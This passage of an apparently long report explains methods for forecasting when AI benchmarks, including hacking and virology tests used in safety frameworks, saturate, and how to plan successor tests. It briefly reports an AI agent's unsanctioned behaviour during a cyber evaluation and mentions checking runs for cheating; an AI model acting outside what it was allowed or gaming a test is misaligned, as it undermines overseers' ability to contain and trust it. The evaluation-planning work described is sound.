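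When the ceiling is unknown, S-curve forecasts can disagree widely about when growth stops accelerating. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found that growth had stopped accelerating in June 2025. METR's own S-curve had put that point far in the future. The new curve fitted the existing data much better than METR's exponential did, but it had an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues also minimised errors in the horizon itself rather than its logarithm, which gives most of the weight to the few newest models. They presented the result as evidence that such forecasts are fragile, not as a rigorous forecast. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists it among slowdowns that people called too early.

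The type of S-curve matters too, especially near the ceiling. The Gompertz curve is a common alternative:

score(t) = L × e^(−e^(−k(t − m)))

A logistic curve is steepest at half the ceiling and is symmetrical. A Gompertz curve is steepest at about 37% of the ceiling and takes longer over the last stretch. Suppose the best score took a year to rise from 20% to 50%, and the ceiling is 100%. Both curves can pass through those two points exactly, but they then diverge:

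| Target score | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19 more months | 27 more months |
| 95% | 25 more months | 37 more months |

Existing data rarely settle which curve is right. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted logistic, Gompertz and straight-line models to the best scores on five well-known benchmarks, each with seven to ten data points, and compared the fits using AIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters and on which lower is better. For MMLU, a general knowledge test, the logistic curve had an AIC of 25.9 and the Gompertz 26.1, practically a tie. Straight lines fitted best on two mathematics benchmarks. On the coding test HumanEval, the best fit was a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 104%, an impossible score. Forecasters should therefore set the ceiling from an audit of the tasks rather than from the fitted curve, though the audit may be wrong too,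 as it was for SWE-bench Verified.

Some forecasters avoid choosing a curve by looking only a short way ahead. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) extends the recent trend in a benchmark's average score in a straight line for 30 days. It gives this projection only a 20% weight in its measure of resistance to saturation, because short-term projections are uncertain.

### From date to general ability to score

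One test has few record scores, but models improve at many things together. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use this to split the forecast into two steps:

general ability = c × release date + d

score = σ(e × general ability + f)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The forecaster fits the straight line only to models that were the best when they came out. The forecaster can fit the S-curve to every model with a score on the test, including weak ones, because the relation between ability and score should be the same for all of them. This provides more data for estimating the S-curve, which a date-only fit estimates badly.

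Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of general ability. The first, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best accounts for the differences between models. The second is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Elo works like a chess rating and has no maximum.

To compare the methods, they took 38 models and six benchmarks, split the models into four groups by release date, and repeatedly used the earlier groups to predict the next. They also tried replacing the release date with the amount of computing used in training. The table gives the typical error for the best models, as a fraction of the full score:

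| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |

In forecasts from release dates, the extra step cut the error by about a third with PC-1 and about a quarter with Elo. In forecasts from training compute, going through Elo increased the error, so an intermediate step doesn't always help. The comparison is limited because there were few leading models and some forecasts covered only two months.

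These are errors in the score, and a planner needs the error in the date, which is roughly

error in months = error in score ÷ monthly rise in score

If the best score is rising by 3 points a month, an error of 9.5 points shifts the date by about three months. Near the ceiling, where it may rise by only 1 point a month, the same error shifts the date by more than nine months.

Pimpale and colleagues then applied the Elo method to three tests of AI agents. Their best guess was that agents with strong elicitation would reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. The best score passed 90% in February 2026, before that interval began. The interval for matching experts on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

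The forecast saturation date for SWE-bench Verified depended heavily on elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the study's simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The forecast date for reaching 90% was January 2028 with the simple scaffold and March 2026 with the best public one. Forecasters therefore have to specify the level of elicitation they assume.

The method fails when the relation between date and ability changes. Nearly all the models used for the forecasts came from a period when progress depended mainly on larger training runs. Pimpale and colleagues warned that models trained to reason at length before answering might improve faster.

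### Putting many tests on one scale

Ability scores from a fixed set of benchmarks eventually saturate along with the benchmarks. A longer-lasting approach is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. If some students took both exams, their results show which exam was harder, and the examiner can then put everyone on the same scale.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Each model gets one number for capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and the expected score is

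score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Fitting the formula means adjusting the capability, difficulty and slope values together until it reproduces the known scores as closely as possible.

Only differences between C and D affect the score, so the scale needs two fixed points. For the current version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index now covers 59 benchmarks, including Cybench, ExploitBench and METR's time horizons, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales scores to account for lucky guesses and known faulty questions.

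Rearranging the formula gives the capability at which a model should reach a target score s, and dividing by the rate of progress gives a date:

capability needed = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

months left = 12 × (capability needed − best current capability) ÷ points gained per year

Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training. How long a benchmark takes to saturate also depends heavily on its slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a rise from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points, or 11 months at 14 points a year. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems with a slope of 0.08, the same rise takes about 35 points, or two and a half years.

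The formula predicts that a model will score 90% on WeirdML at a capability of about 173. Claude Fable 5 set the capability record of 162.5 in June 2026, so the forecast date is about nine months later, in March 2027. But the 90% interval for Fable 5's capability runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and that uncertainty alone puts the date anywhere from 6 to 12 months after June 2026.

The rate may also be wrong for this benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of trend on four measures of progress, fitting each to early data and checking its predictions over the following six months. Three measures had sped up with reasoning models, but the fourth, built from WeirdML results, had not. Those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. A maintainer of a virology test has little reason to assume that its scores will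 rise at the same rate.

The main weakness of a joined scale is that it treats capability as a single number. In Ho and colleagues' data, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, which is good but still allows large errors on particular tests. Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse on a test with images. Krakauer found that one general factor explained 92% of the variation between models on four benchmarks in 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. The later figure comes from four models, so it is at most weak evidence. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single number with four abilities. This should describe specialised models better, but it needs more data on each test.

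*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the distances on such a scale depend on modelling assumptions, as with IQ points. The steady 14 points a year may therefore be partly a product of the chosen formula. This matters less for forecasting a score than for claims about how much more capable one model is than another, because the forecaster converts the points back into a score.

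A bigger problem for new tests is that their difficulty is hard to estimate before any model does well on them. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make saturation look further away than it is. They suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may work better if it measures something unlike what the other benchmarks measure.

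In simulations, the scale usually detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no change. An alarm is therefore a reason to recalculate the forecast, but it is not enough evidence to establish a new rate of progress.

The scale can also show when a test will stop ranking models well. A comment on *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that item response theory measures how precisely a question locates a test-taker's ability. This precision, called information, is α² × P × (1 − P) in the standard formula, where P is the chance of success and α is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. Information is highest at P = 0.5. At P = 0.95 it is about a fifth of that, so a test needs roughly five times as many questions to separate two models equally well.

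### Counting doublings

For a test whose tasks have known lengths in human time, the forecast can be a single line:

months left = doubling time × log₂(longest task ÷ current time horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of times the horizon must double to reach the length of the longest tasks. If the best model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the longest tasks take 32 hours and the doubling time is four months, the horizon must double log₂(32 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.4 times, which takes about 5.7 months. Within six months, the best model would be able to do half of the longest tasks, even if the suite now seems to have plenty of room.

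A model that solves half of the 32-hour tasks has not saturated them. With the success curve from the previous section and a steepness of 1, a model that solves 90% of them has a horizon of 9 × 32 = 288 hours. By the same arithmetic, reaching that horizon takes 18 months. Measurements become unreliable somewhere between 50% and 90% success.

The doubling time is the hardest input to choose. The AI safety research firm Lyptus Research estimated 9.8 months for hacking tasks since 2019 and 5.7 since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI estimated 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 in February 2026. For software tasks since 2019, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days. In the same example these estimates produce very different answers:

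| Doubling time | Months until the horizon reaches 32 hours |
|---|---|
| 9.8 months (hacking, since 2019) | 14 |
| 8 months (hacking, AISI's estimate in November 2025) | 11 |
| 196 days (software, since 2019) | 9 |
| 5.7 months (hacking, since 2024) | 8 |
| 4.7 months (hacking, AISI's estimate in February 2026) | 7 |

An estimate can look stable when models are left out one at a time and still fail to predict later models. AISI's February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months under this test, yet the next two models AISI reported on far exceeded the trend. The test can show whether a single model distorts the estimate, but it can't detect a later change in the trend.

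The token limit affects both the horizon and the doubling time. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The higher limit also shortened the recent doubling time from 67–91 days to 40–50. At that pace, the 32-hour suite would saturate in about two months.

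If every human time is too long by the same factor, the forecast of when the suite will saturate doesn't change, because the longest task and the model's horizon are both too long by that factor and it cancels out of the formula. The error does change a forecast of when a model will cross a fixed threshold, such as 40 hours in a safety framework. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found would move that date by log₂(2.3) = 1.2 doublings, or almost five months if the horizon doubles every four months.

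The formula also assumes that each doubling of task length is an equal step for a model. Fithian found this roughly true above 30 minutes but not between 2 and 30 minutes, so the assumption is poor for a model with a horizon of a few minutes.

### Asking forecasters

Forecasters can account for things that no curve includes, such as a coming model release or a company's decision to train for a particular test. In a survey, the organiser asks each forecaster for a score on a given date, or for the chance that the best score will pass a given level by then. Organisers often report the median answer because one extreme guess hardly affects it. In a prediction market, people trade contracts on the outcome. If a contract that pays $1 if a model passes 90% by June trades at 55 cents, the price implies a chance of roughly 55%.

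Asking for the chance of saturation by each of several dates gives a distribution over possible dates. Suppose the chance that the top score passes 90% is 20% by the end of March, 55% by the end of June and 80% by the end of September. The median date is then around mid-June, and there is a 20% chance that the test lasts beyond September.

Surveying forecasters works only if they know something useful and don't all get it from the same source. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the reasoning behind the median forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified. The score was 72% when the survey began and 81% at the end of the year. Some forecasters thought the tasks suited reasoning models, or that companies were working hard to raise their scores. Others expected benchmarks to saturate quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. This last group was fitting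 a curve by eye, so their forecasts shouldn't count as separate evidence from a fitted curve. Experienced forecasters can also be wrong. Cotra found her own January 2026 forecasts for software engineering much too conservative a month later.

A forecasting question also needs a clear way to settle it. METR warns that its published time horizons aren't a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and sometimes publishes long after it starts measuring. A prediction market that depends on those figures could settle months after a model had passed the target. For a private biology test, outsiders may have no scores to forecast from.

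### A recipe for a range of dates

The following steps use an invented hacking test with 100 tasks, a ceiling near 100% and a danger threshold of 60%. The best score has risen from 20% to 40% in nine months.

1. Set separate targets for the loss of rule-out power and for saturation. With 100 tasks, a score of 52% already has an upper 95% confidence limit of 60%, so the test stops ruling out danger at 52%. Take 90% as the saturation target, unless an audit of the tasks suggests a lower ceiling.

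2. Measure the current score with the strongest elicitation available. If better tools raise it from 40% to 48%, a logistic curve with the same speed puts the loss of rule-out power about six weeks away instead of four months.

3. Calculate both dates by several methods. For the joined scale in this table, the test has a slope of 0.15 and the best models gain 14 points a year.

| Method | Rule-out power lost | Saturated |
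|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 4 months | 24 months |
| Gompertz curve | 5 months | 35 months |
| Joined scale | 3 months | 15 months |

The methods' forecasts differ by less than three months for the first date and by 20 months for the second. The first target is close to scores that models have already achieved, so the choice of curve hardly affects its forecast date.

4. Widen each range for noise in the scores. Resample the tasks, refit the curves and keep the middle 80% or 90% of the dates. If the tasks have known lengths, repeat the doubling calculation with the fastest and slowest credible doubling times.

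5. Allow for a change in the trend. Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that a poorly understood trend will last about as long again as it already has. In one version of this rule, a trend that has lasted x months has a y/(x + y) chance of changing within the next y months. The current trend in Epoch AI's index began 27 months ago, so the chance of a change is 13% within four months and 47% within 24. The saturation date therefore needs a much wider range than the date for losing rule-out power.

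6. Compare the results with the lifespans of similar tests and with any independent forecasts. If the curves give a new cyber range three years and recent ones lasted a few months, look for the reason before using the longer figure.

7. Match the dates to expected model releases. Best scores rise in jumps, so "four months" may really mean the next major model or the one after it. Recalculate after each release and keep the old forecasts, so that their errors can set the width of the next range.

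## How earlier forecasts turned out

Enough published forecasts can now be checked against results to assess the methods behind them. Forecasts for a year or less ahead were mostly close. Longer-range forecasts usually gave dates that were too late, sometimes by years.

### Curve forecasts for three tests

In March 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for January 2026 and the dates when agents would reach certain targets. The table gives their forecasts for strong elicitation, except on RE-Bench, where they had results only from lightly elicited models.

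| Test | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score by then | Target | Forecast date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 66% | 82% | 90% | December 2026 | February 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1 (expert level) | December 2026 | By the end of 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | 90% | March 2026 | April 2026 |

Scores on Cybench reached 90% ten months before the forecast date and two months before the start of the 95% interval. Pimpale and colleagues had calculated that interval by refitting their curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data. This method accounts for noise in the scores but not for a change in the rate of progress. The interval also extended further after the forecast date than before it.

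The forecast may have been off by more than ten months. After Anthropic corrected grading mistakes, its revised score for Claude Opus 4.5 showed that models had almost reached the target in November 2025, 13 months before the forecast date.

RE-Bench also came in about a year early. The date fell inside the forecast's 95% interval, but that interval was nearly eight years wide.

The SWE-bench Verified forecast was off by only a month, partly because two errors cancelled out. Pimpale and colleagues expected a model with a simple scaffold to score 54% in January 2026. The five best models on Vals AI's leaderboard, which also uses a simple scaffold, scored between 77.4% and 78.8% early that year. The two set-ups differ, but probably not enough to explain a gap of more than 20 points. So the models themselves had improved much faster than expected, while elaborate scaffolds added much less than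 they had a year earlier.

### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results:

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, or 71.7% after OpenAI's o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
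| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

Most of the forecasters had worked in or studied AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Even this group underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely reasons. Some forecasters cited the difficulty of the puzzles but didn't extrapolate from existing scores. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny.

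The error looks smaller when measured in time. The best Cybench score was at most 60% in September 2025 and was 82% in November, so it passed 62% only one to three months before the forecast date.

The survey did much better than the curve on RE-Bench (1.1 against 0.73). On Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, the two methods produced nearly the same forecasts and both missed in the same direction, so a planner who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

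The forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified was the one clear overestimate. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held the scores down, because the many models it had run had solved 87% of the tasks between them. By April 2026 the best score was 93.9%, so the forecast was less than four months too early.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during the year. The median forecast was 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in biological, chemical and nuclear risks. All three happened. The average squared error of these probabilities (the Brier score, where lower is better) is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much, but the results provide no evidence that forecasters could predict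 these ratings.

In biology, many forecasters argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat. But OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered meaningful help for people with basic training, which Epoch AI thinks the forecasters underestimated. Nobody could settle a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework in April 2025.

### A 16-minute time horizon

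A planner at the UK AI Security Institute could have calculated when models would saturate its short hacking tasks. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on these tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. The horizon had to double about 5.5 times (log₂(720 ÷ 16)) to reach 12 hours.

| Doubling time | Time for 5.5 doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
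| 8 months (AISI's November 2025 estimate) | 44 months | May 2029 |
| 4.7 months (its February 2026 estimate) | 26 months | November 2027 |

Claude Mythos Preview came out about seven months after Sonnet 4.5, and AISI found that it solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

AISI did not make this forecast, and it warned that its fitted curve was not a prediction. The calculation simplifies by starting from one model's estimated horizon instead of the fitted curve, and by treating an 80% success rate at 12 hours as the end of the suite's useful life. It also relies on expert guesses for the length of many tasks, and six tasks are too few to establish that Mythos Preview's horizon was 12 hours.

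None of this is enough to make the trend fit the result. Seven months of progress would have raised the horizon from 16 minutes to 45 at the February rate, or to only 29 at the November rate. Even a model with a 45-minute horizon would be very unlikely to solve every task of eight hours or more on every attempt.

AISI left open whether the two latest models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. On METR's software tasks, it calculated a doubling time since late 2024 of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. A single model can therefore make a test useless years early while hardly changing the long-run rate.

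### Biology tests and laboratory work

The largest error came from a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most participants thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

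The median expert thought this achievement would raise the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. The achievement came at least five years before most of the experts expected it.

The forecasters probably misjudged what models could already do more than they misjudged the rate of progress. In SecureBio's results, some 2024 models already scored above the average virologist. Forecasters can avoid this kind of mistake by testing current models before they extrapolate. However, this result is not typical of the 13 possible capabilities in the survey, because the institute thought that only one other had probably arrived by then.

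Forecasters made the opposite error about laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted three core laboratory tasks. The group included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts.

| | Novices with internet only | Novices with internet and AI |
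|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant effect. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

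After seeing the results, forecasters expected a 7% success rate with AI if someone repeated the trial in 2026. The middle half of their answers ran only from 6% to 7.5%. That range looks too narrow, since the later reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she guessed higher because progress might have sped up. After METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Reaching 100 hours would take just over three more doublings in ten months.

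METR's suite at the time couldn't show whether either forecast was right, because its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra had anticipated this problem. She doubted that her colleagues could build enough new tasks of a similar kind to measure horizons through the end of the year.

Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific achievements in games, event planning, video, game design and mathematics. In each area she chose one task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and a harder one that she put at 20%. Those probabilities imply an average of five successes by the end of the year. In August she counted about four so far, including two doubtful cases (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

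She estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, so something she expected to take 12 months would take eight or nine. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, while event planning and video were roughly on schedule. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

### Why the forecasts missed

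Breaks in the trend caused some of the largest errors. One was the shift to longer reasoning, which Pimpale and colleagues had warned could make progress faster than they forecast. Anthropic measured another break in April 2026, using its own version of Epoch AI's capability index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Its models had recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the data. The company attributed the gains it could identify to particular advances by human researchers, which a curve fitted to earlier scores could not have accounted for.

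Better elicitation can have the same effect as a new model. In February 2026 Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4.6 could speed up a piece of low-level machine learning code. The model made it 190 times as fast with the company's standard scaffold and 427 times as fast with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work, so the model passed that mark only with the experimental scaffold. Elicitation may also help explain the Cybench error. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score only 11 points higher with strong elicitation than with weak on Cybench, compared with 33 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. They thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into Cybench.

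Larger computing budgets can also make forecasts late. When AISI raised its token limit, the best models' horizon on hacking tasks grew about sevenfold, or 2.8 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, that equals about 13 months of progress. A forecast made under the low limit and checked under the high one would be more than a year late even if nobody released a new model. Larger budgets can't explain how quickly Mythos Preview finished AISI's longest tasks, though, because AISI kept the low limit for that comparison.

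The best model's current capability is hard to measure when few tests challenge it. Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, so the model's position on the company's index was very uncertain. METR had the same problem with Opus 4.6. This uncertainty can make a forecast of saturation too early or too late, whereas better elicitation and larger budgets nearly always make saturation come sooner.

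The overestimates mostly concern what models can do outside tests. Forecasters expected good written answers to help novices in a laboratory, but in mid-2025 such answers didn't help noticeably. In February 2026 Anthropic expected "with high probability" that models could soon cross its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. In April it judged that Claude Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. Replacing them is a more demanding standard, and only two months had passed, so the April judgment is weak evidence that the February expectation was too high.

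Anthropic's evidence in February included a survey of 16 staff, five of whom said that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher or probably could within three months. When the company followed up, all five either had meant a different threshold or became more pessimistic, which reduced the count to zero. The company described no similar follow-up with the other 11, so that count may be too low.

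### Are dangerous capability tests harder to forecast?

Dangerous capability tests have probably been harder to forecast than general ones, but the evidence is mixed. Of the four percentage scores in the AI Digest survey, the forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, had the largest error. But the forecast for OSWorld, a general test, was also off by almost 13 points, and the one for RE-Bench, which measures an ability that safety frameworks cover, was almost exactly right.

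Forecast accuracy probably depends less on a test's subject than on the available data. Hacking and biology tests often have few published scores, and outsiders have to guess what companies will choose to report. Many of these tests are private, so forecasters may not know the current score or the trend. People have often put less effort into elicitation on them than on a popular coding benchmark, which leaves more room for a sudden rise. Cyber ranges that count only complete attacks can go from unsolved to solved with a single model release, as Zero Energy did, which surprised even AISI's own staff.

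A maintainer can fix some of this by running every new model with a large budget and keeping the results. That would probably have prevented the error on the virology test, but it would not have predicted Mythos Preview.

Saturation dates also come too late for most safety decisions. Even a perfect forecast of when models would reach 90% on Cybench could have given a date three months after the test could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities.

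### How much earlier to prepare

A planner can estimate a safety margin by comparing the predicted time to each event with the actual time. The AISI row uses the calculation above, with the doubling time available in November 2025.

| Forecast | Months allowed | Months taken | Taken ÷ allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified at 90% (Pimpale and colleagues) | 12 | 13 | 1.1 |
| RE-Bench at 1.1 (AI Digest survey) | 12 | About 12 | About 1 |
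| Cybench at 62% (AI Digest survey) | 12 | 9 to 11 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Cotra's achievements | Up to 12 | – | About 0.7 |
| Cybench at 90% (Pimpale and colleagues) | 21 | 11 | 0.5 |
| RE-Bench at 1 (Pimpale and colleagues) | 21 | 9 or fewer | 0.4 or less |
| AISI's longest tasks | 44 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Virology test, best expert team | 60 or more | A few | Under 0.1 |

The forecasts of a year or less needed only a modest correction, while the longer ones all overestimated the wait by a factor of about two or more. Part of that pattern comes from timing, because a 2025 forecast for 2030 can already have proved too late but cannot yet have proved too early. The three forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues are less open to this bias because all have come due, and two of them still overestimated the wait by a factor of about two.

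A rough rule for when to have other evidence ready follows from the table. If the median forecast is a year away or less, the evidence should be ready after two thirds of that time. If the forecast is one to two years away, the evidence should be ready in eight months, and if it is further away, after a third of the time. This would have been early enough for every row except the last two, although only just for RE-Bench and Cotra's achievements.

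The margin applies separately to each date. In the invented hacking test from the previous section, the logistic curve predicted that the test would lose its rule-out power in 4 months and saturate in 24. The planner should therefore have new evidence for safety decisions in under three months and a new test for ranking models in about eight.

Planning around the early end of a fitted interval is a weaker safeguard. The lower 95% limits would have been early enough for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench but two months late for Cybench. No fixed margin would have been enough for the virology test, because models reached the target almost as soon as they were tested on it.

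## When to start building the next test

A saturation forecast is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Building, validating and adopting a successor can take longer than the old test has left, so the maintainer has to plan backwards from the forecast date.

### What takes the time

Test builders start with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and which steps they would find hard. They then write tasks that stand in for those steps. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, warn against overlooking other routes to the harm. Test builders need experts in the field both to find those routes and to write the tasks. Open Philanthropy, for example, asked applicants for tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more.

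Human baselines are often the most expensive part of a new test. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, estimated that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Failed attempts would add to this, because METR averages only the times from successful attempts.

Validation means running models on the new tasks to find faults in the tasks. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. A successor test also needs scores from older models to continue the trend. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, partly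 because some were no longer available.

Secure hosting keeps the tasks private and the tested model contained. For an open-weight model, METR has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and retains no data. Hacking tests need more protection, because the model may attack something outside the test. AISI has reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during a routine cyber evaluation. In October 2026 it described the security changes it had made to its tests and the changes it still had to make.

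Finally, a developer has to adopt the test into its safety framework and decide which score will trigger which safeguard. It should do this before the next model is ready, because companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release (METR, 2026, drawing on lessons from the Active Site laboratory trial).

Most published figures cover whole projects:

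| Project | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site laboratory trial | More than a year for a team of four | $1.9 million |
| Virology Capabilities Test | – | About $0.4 million |
| LAB-Bench | – | $2.9 million |
| Zero Energy | Five months | – |
| Grants in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Six months to two years | $0.2–5 million |

Another estimate comes from METR's own three suites, which came out about ten months apart, in March 2025, January 2026 and November 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already noted the need for much longer tasks. Even so, from May to November 2026 METR had no suite that could reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

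### The start rule

A simple rule gives the latest safe date to begin:

latest start = early end of the forecast range − lead time

Suppose it is December 1, 2026, and the old test is forecast to saturate between June 2027 and June 2028. If a successor takes eight months to build, work should have started by October 1, 2026, to be ready for the early date. A team that starts now is two months late and will finish in August 2027, so if the old test saturates in June, it will have no replacement in June and July.

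Planning for the middle of the range would be riskier. The team would start in April and aim for December 2027. If the current test saturated in June, the team would go six months without a replacement.

The early end of the forecast is the better guide because starting too soon wastes some money, while starting too late leaves a company without evidence about the model that beat the old test. But a successor shouldn't sit finished for long, because models keep improving in the meantime. If the old test still works after the early date, the team can use the extra months to add harder tasks.

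The record of earlier forecasts suggests leaving a wide margin. By the rough rule in the previous section, a maintainer with an eight-month lead time can wait only if the median forecast puts saturation more than two years away.

For a safety commitment, the date in the rule should be the loss of rule-out power, not saturation.

### How many tests to prepare at once

If tests take eight months to make and last three, a team that builds them one after another will have a working test for only three months in every eight. To avoid gaps, it has to start a new one every three months:

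| Test | Work starts | First use | Stops being useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Month 8 | Month 11 |
| B | Month 3 | Month 11 | Month 14 |
| C | Month 6 | Month 14 | Month 17 |
| D | Month 9 | Month 17 | Month 20 |

From month 6 to month 8, the team works on A, B and C at once. In general, the number of tests in preparation is the lead time divided by the shelf life, rounded up (8 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7, so three).

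Four new tests a year would cost between $1.6 million and $11.6 million at the prices of the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. A harder problem is that the team starts work on B and C before it has any results from A. If A turns out to be too easy or to have a design flaw, B and C may have the same problem.

### Sizing a test to last

The alternative is to build one test that is hard enough to last. For a test whose tasks have known lengths in human time, the calculation is

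task length = current time horizon × 2^(months to last ÷ doubling time)

A 12-hour horizon that doubles every four months would double six times in two years. The tasks must therefore take about 12 × 64 = 768 hours, or 19 working weeks. By then, the best model would solve about half of them.

A test designed to last two years from now would get only 16 months of use, because building it takes eight months. To get two full years of use, the team needs tasks of 12 × 2^(32/4) = 3,072 hours, four times as long as the 768-hour tasks that would last two years from now. A suite of 32-hour tasks would be too easy before anyone used it, because the horizon would reach 48 hours in the eight months of building.

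Human baselines soon become the main limit on building longer tests. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks of 768 hours would take 76,800 hours of expert work. At the hourly cost in the METR researcher's estimate, that would be at least $24 million. Hiring more people wouldn't bring the time below 19 weeks, because each person has to finish a whole task. Having experts estimate how long the tasks take is cheaper but less reliable.

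The answer is also very sensitive to the inputs:

| Current horizon | Doubling time | Task length needed for two years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4.7 months | 410 hours |
| 12 hours | 4 months | 770 hours |
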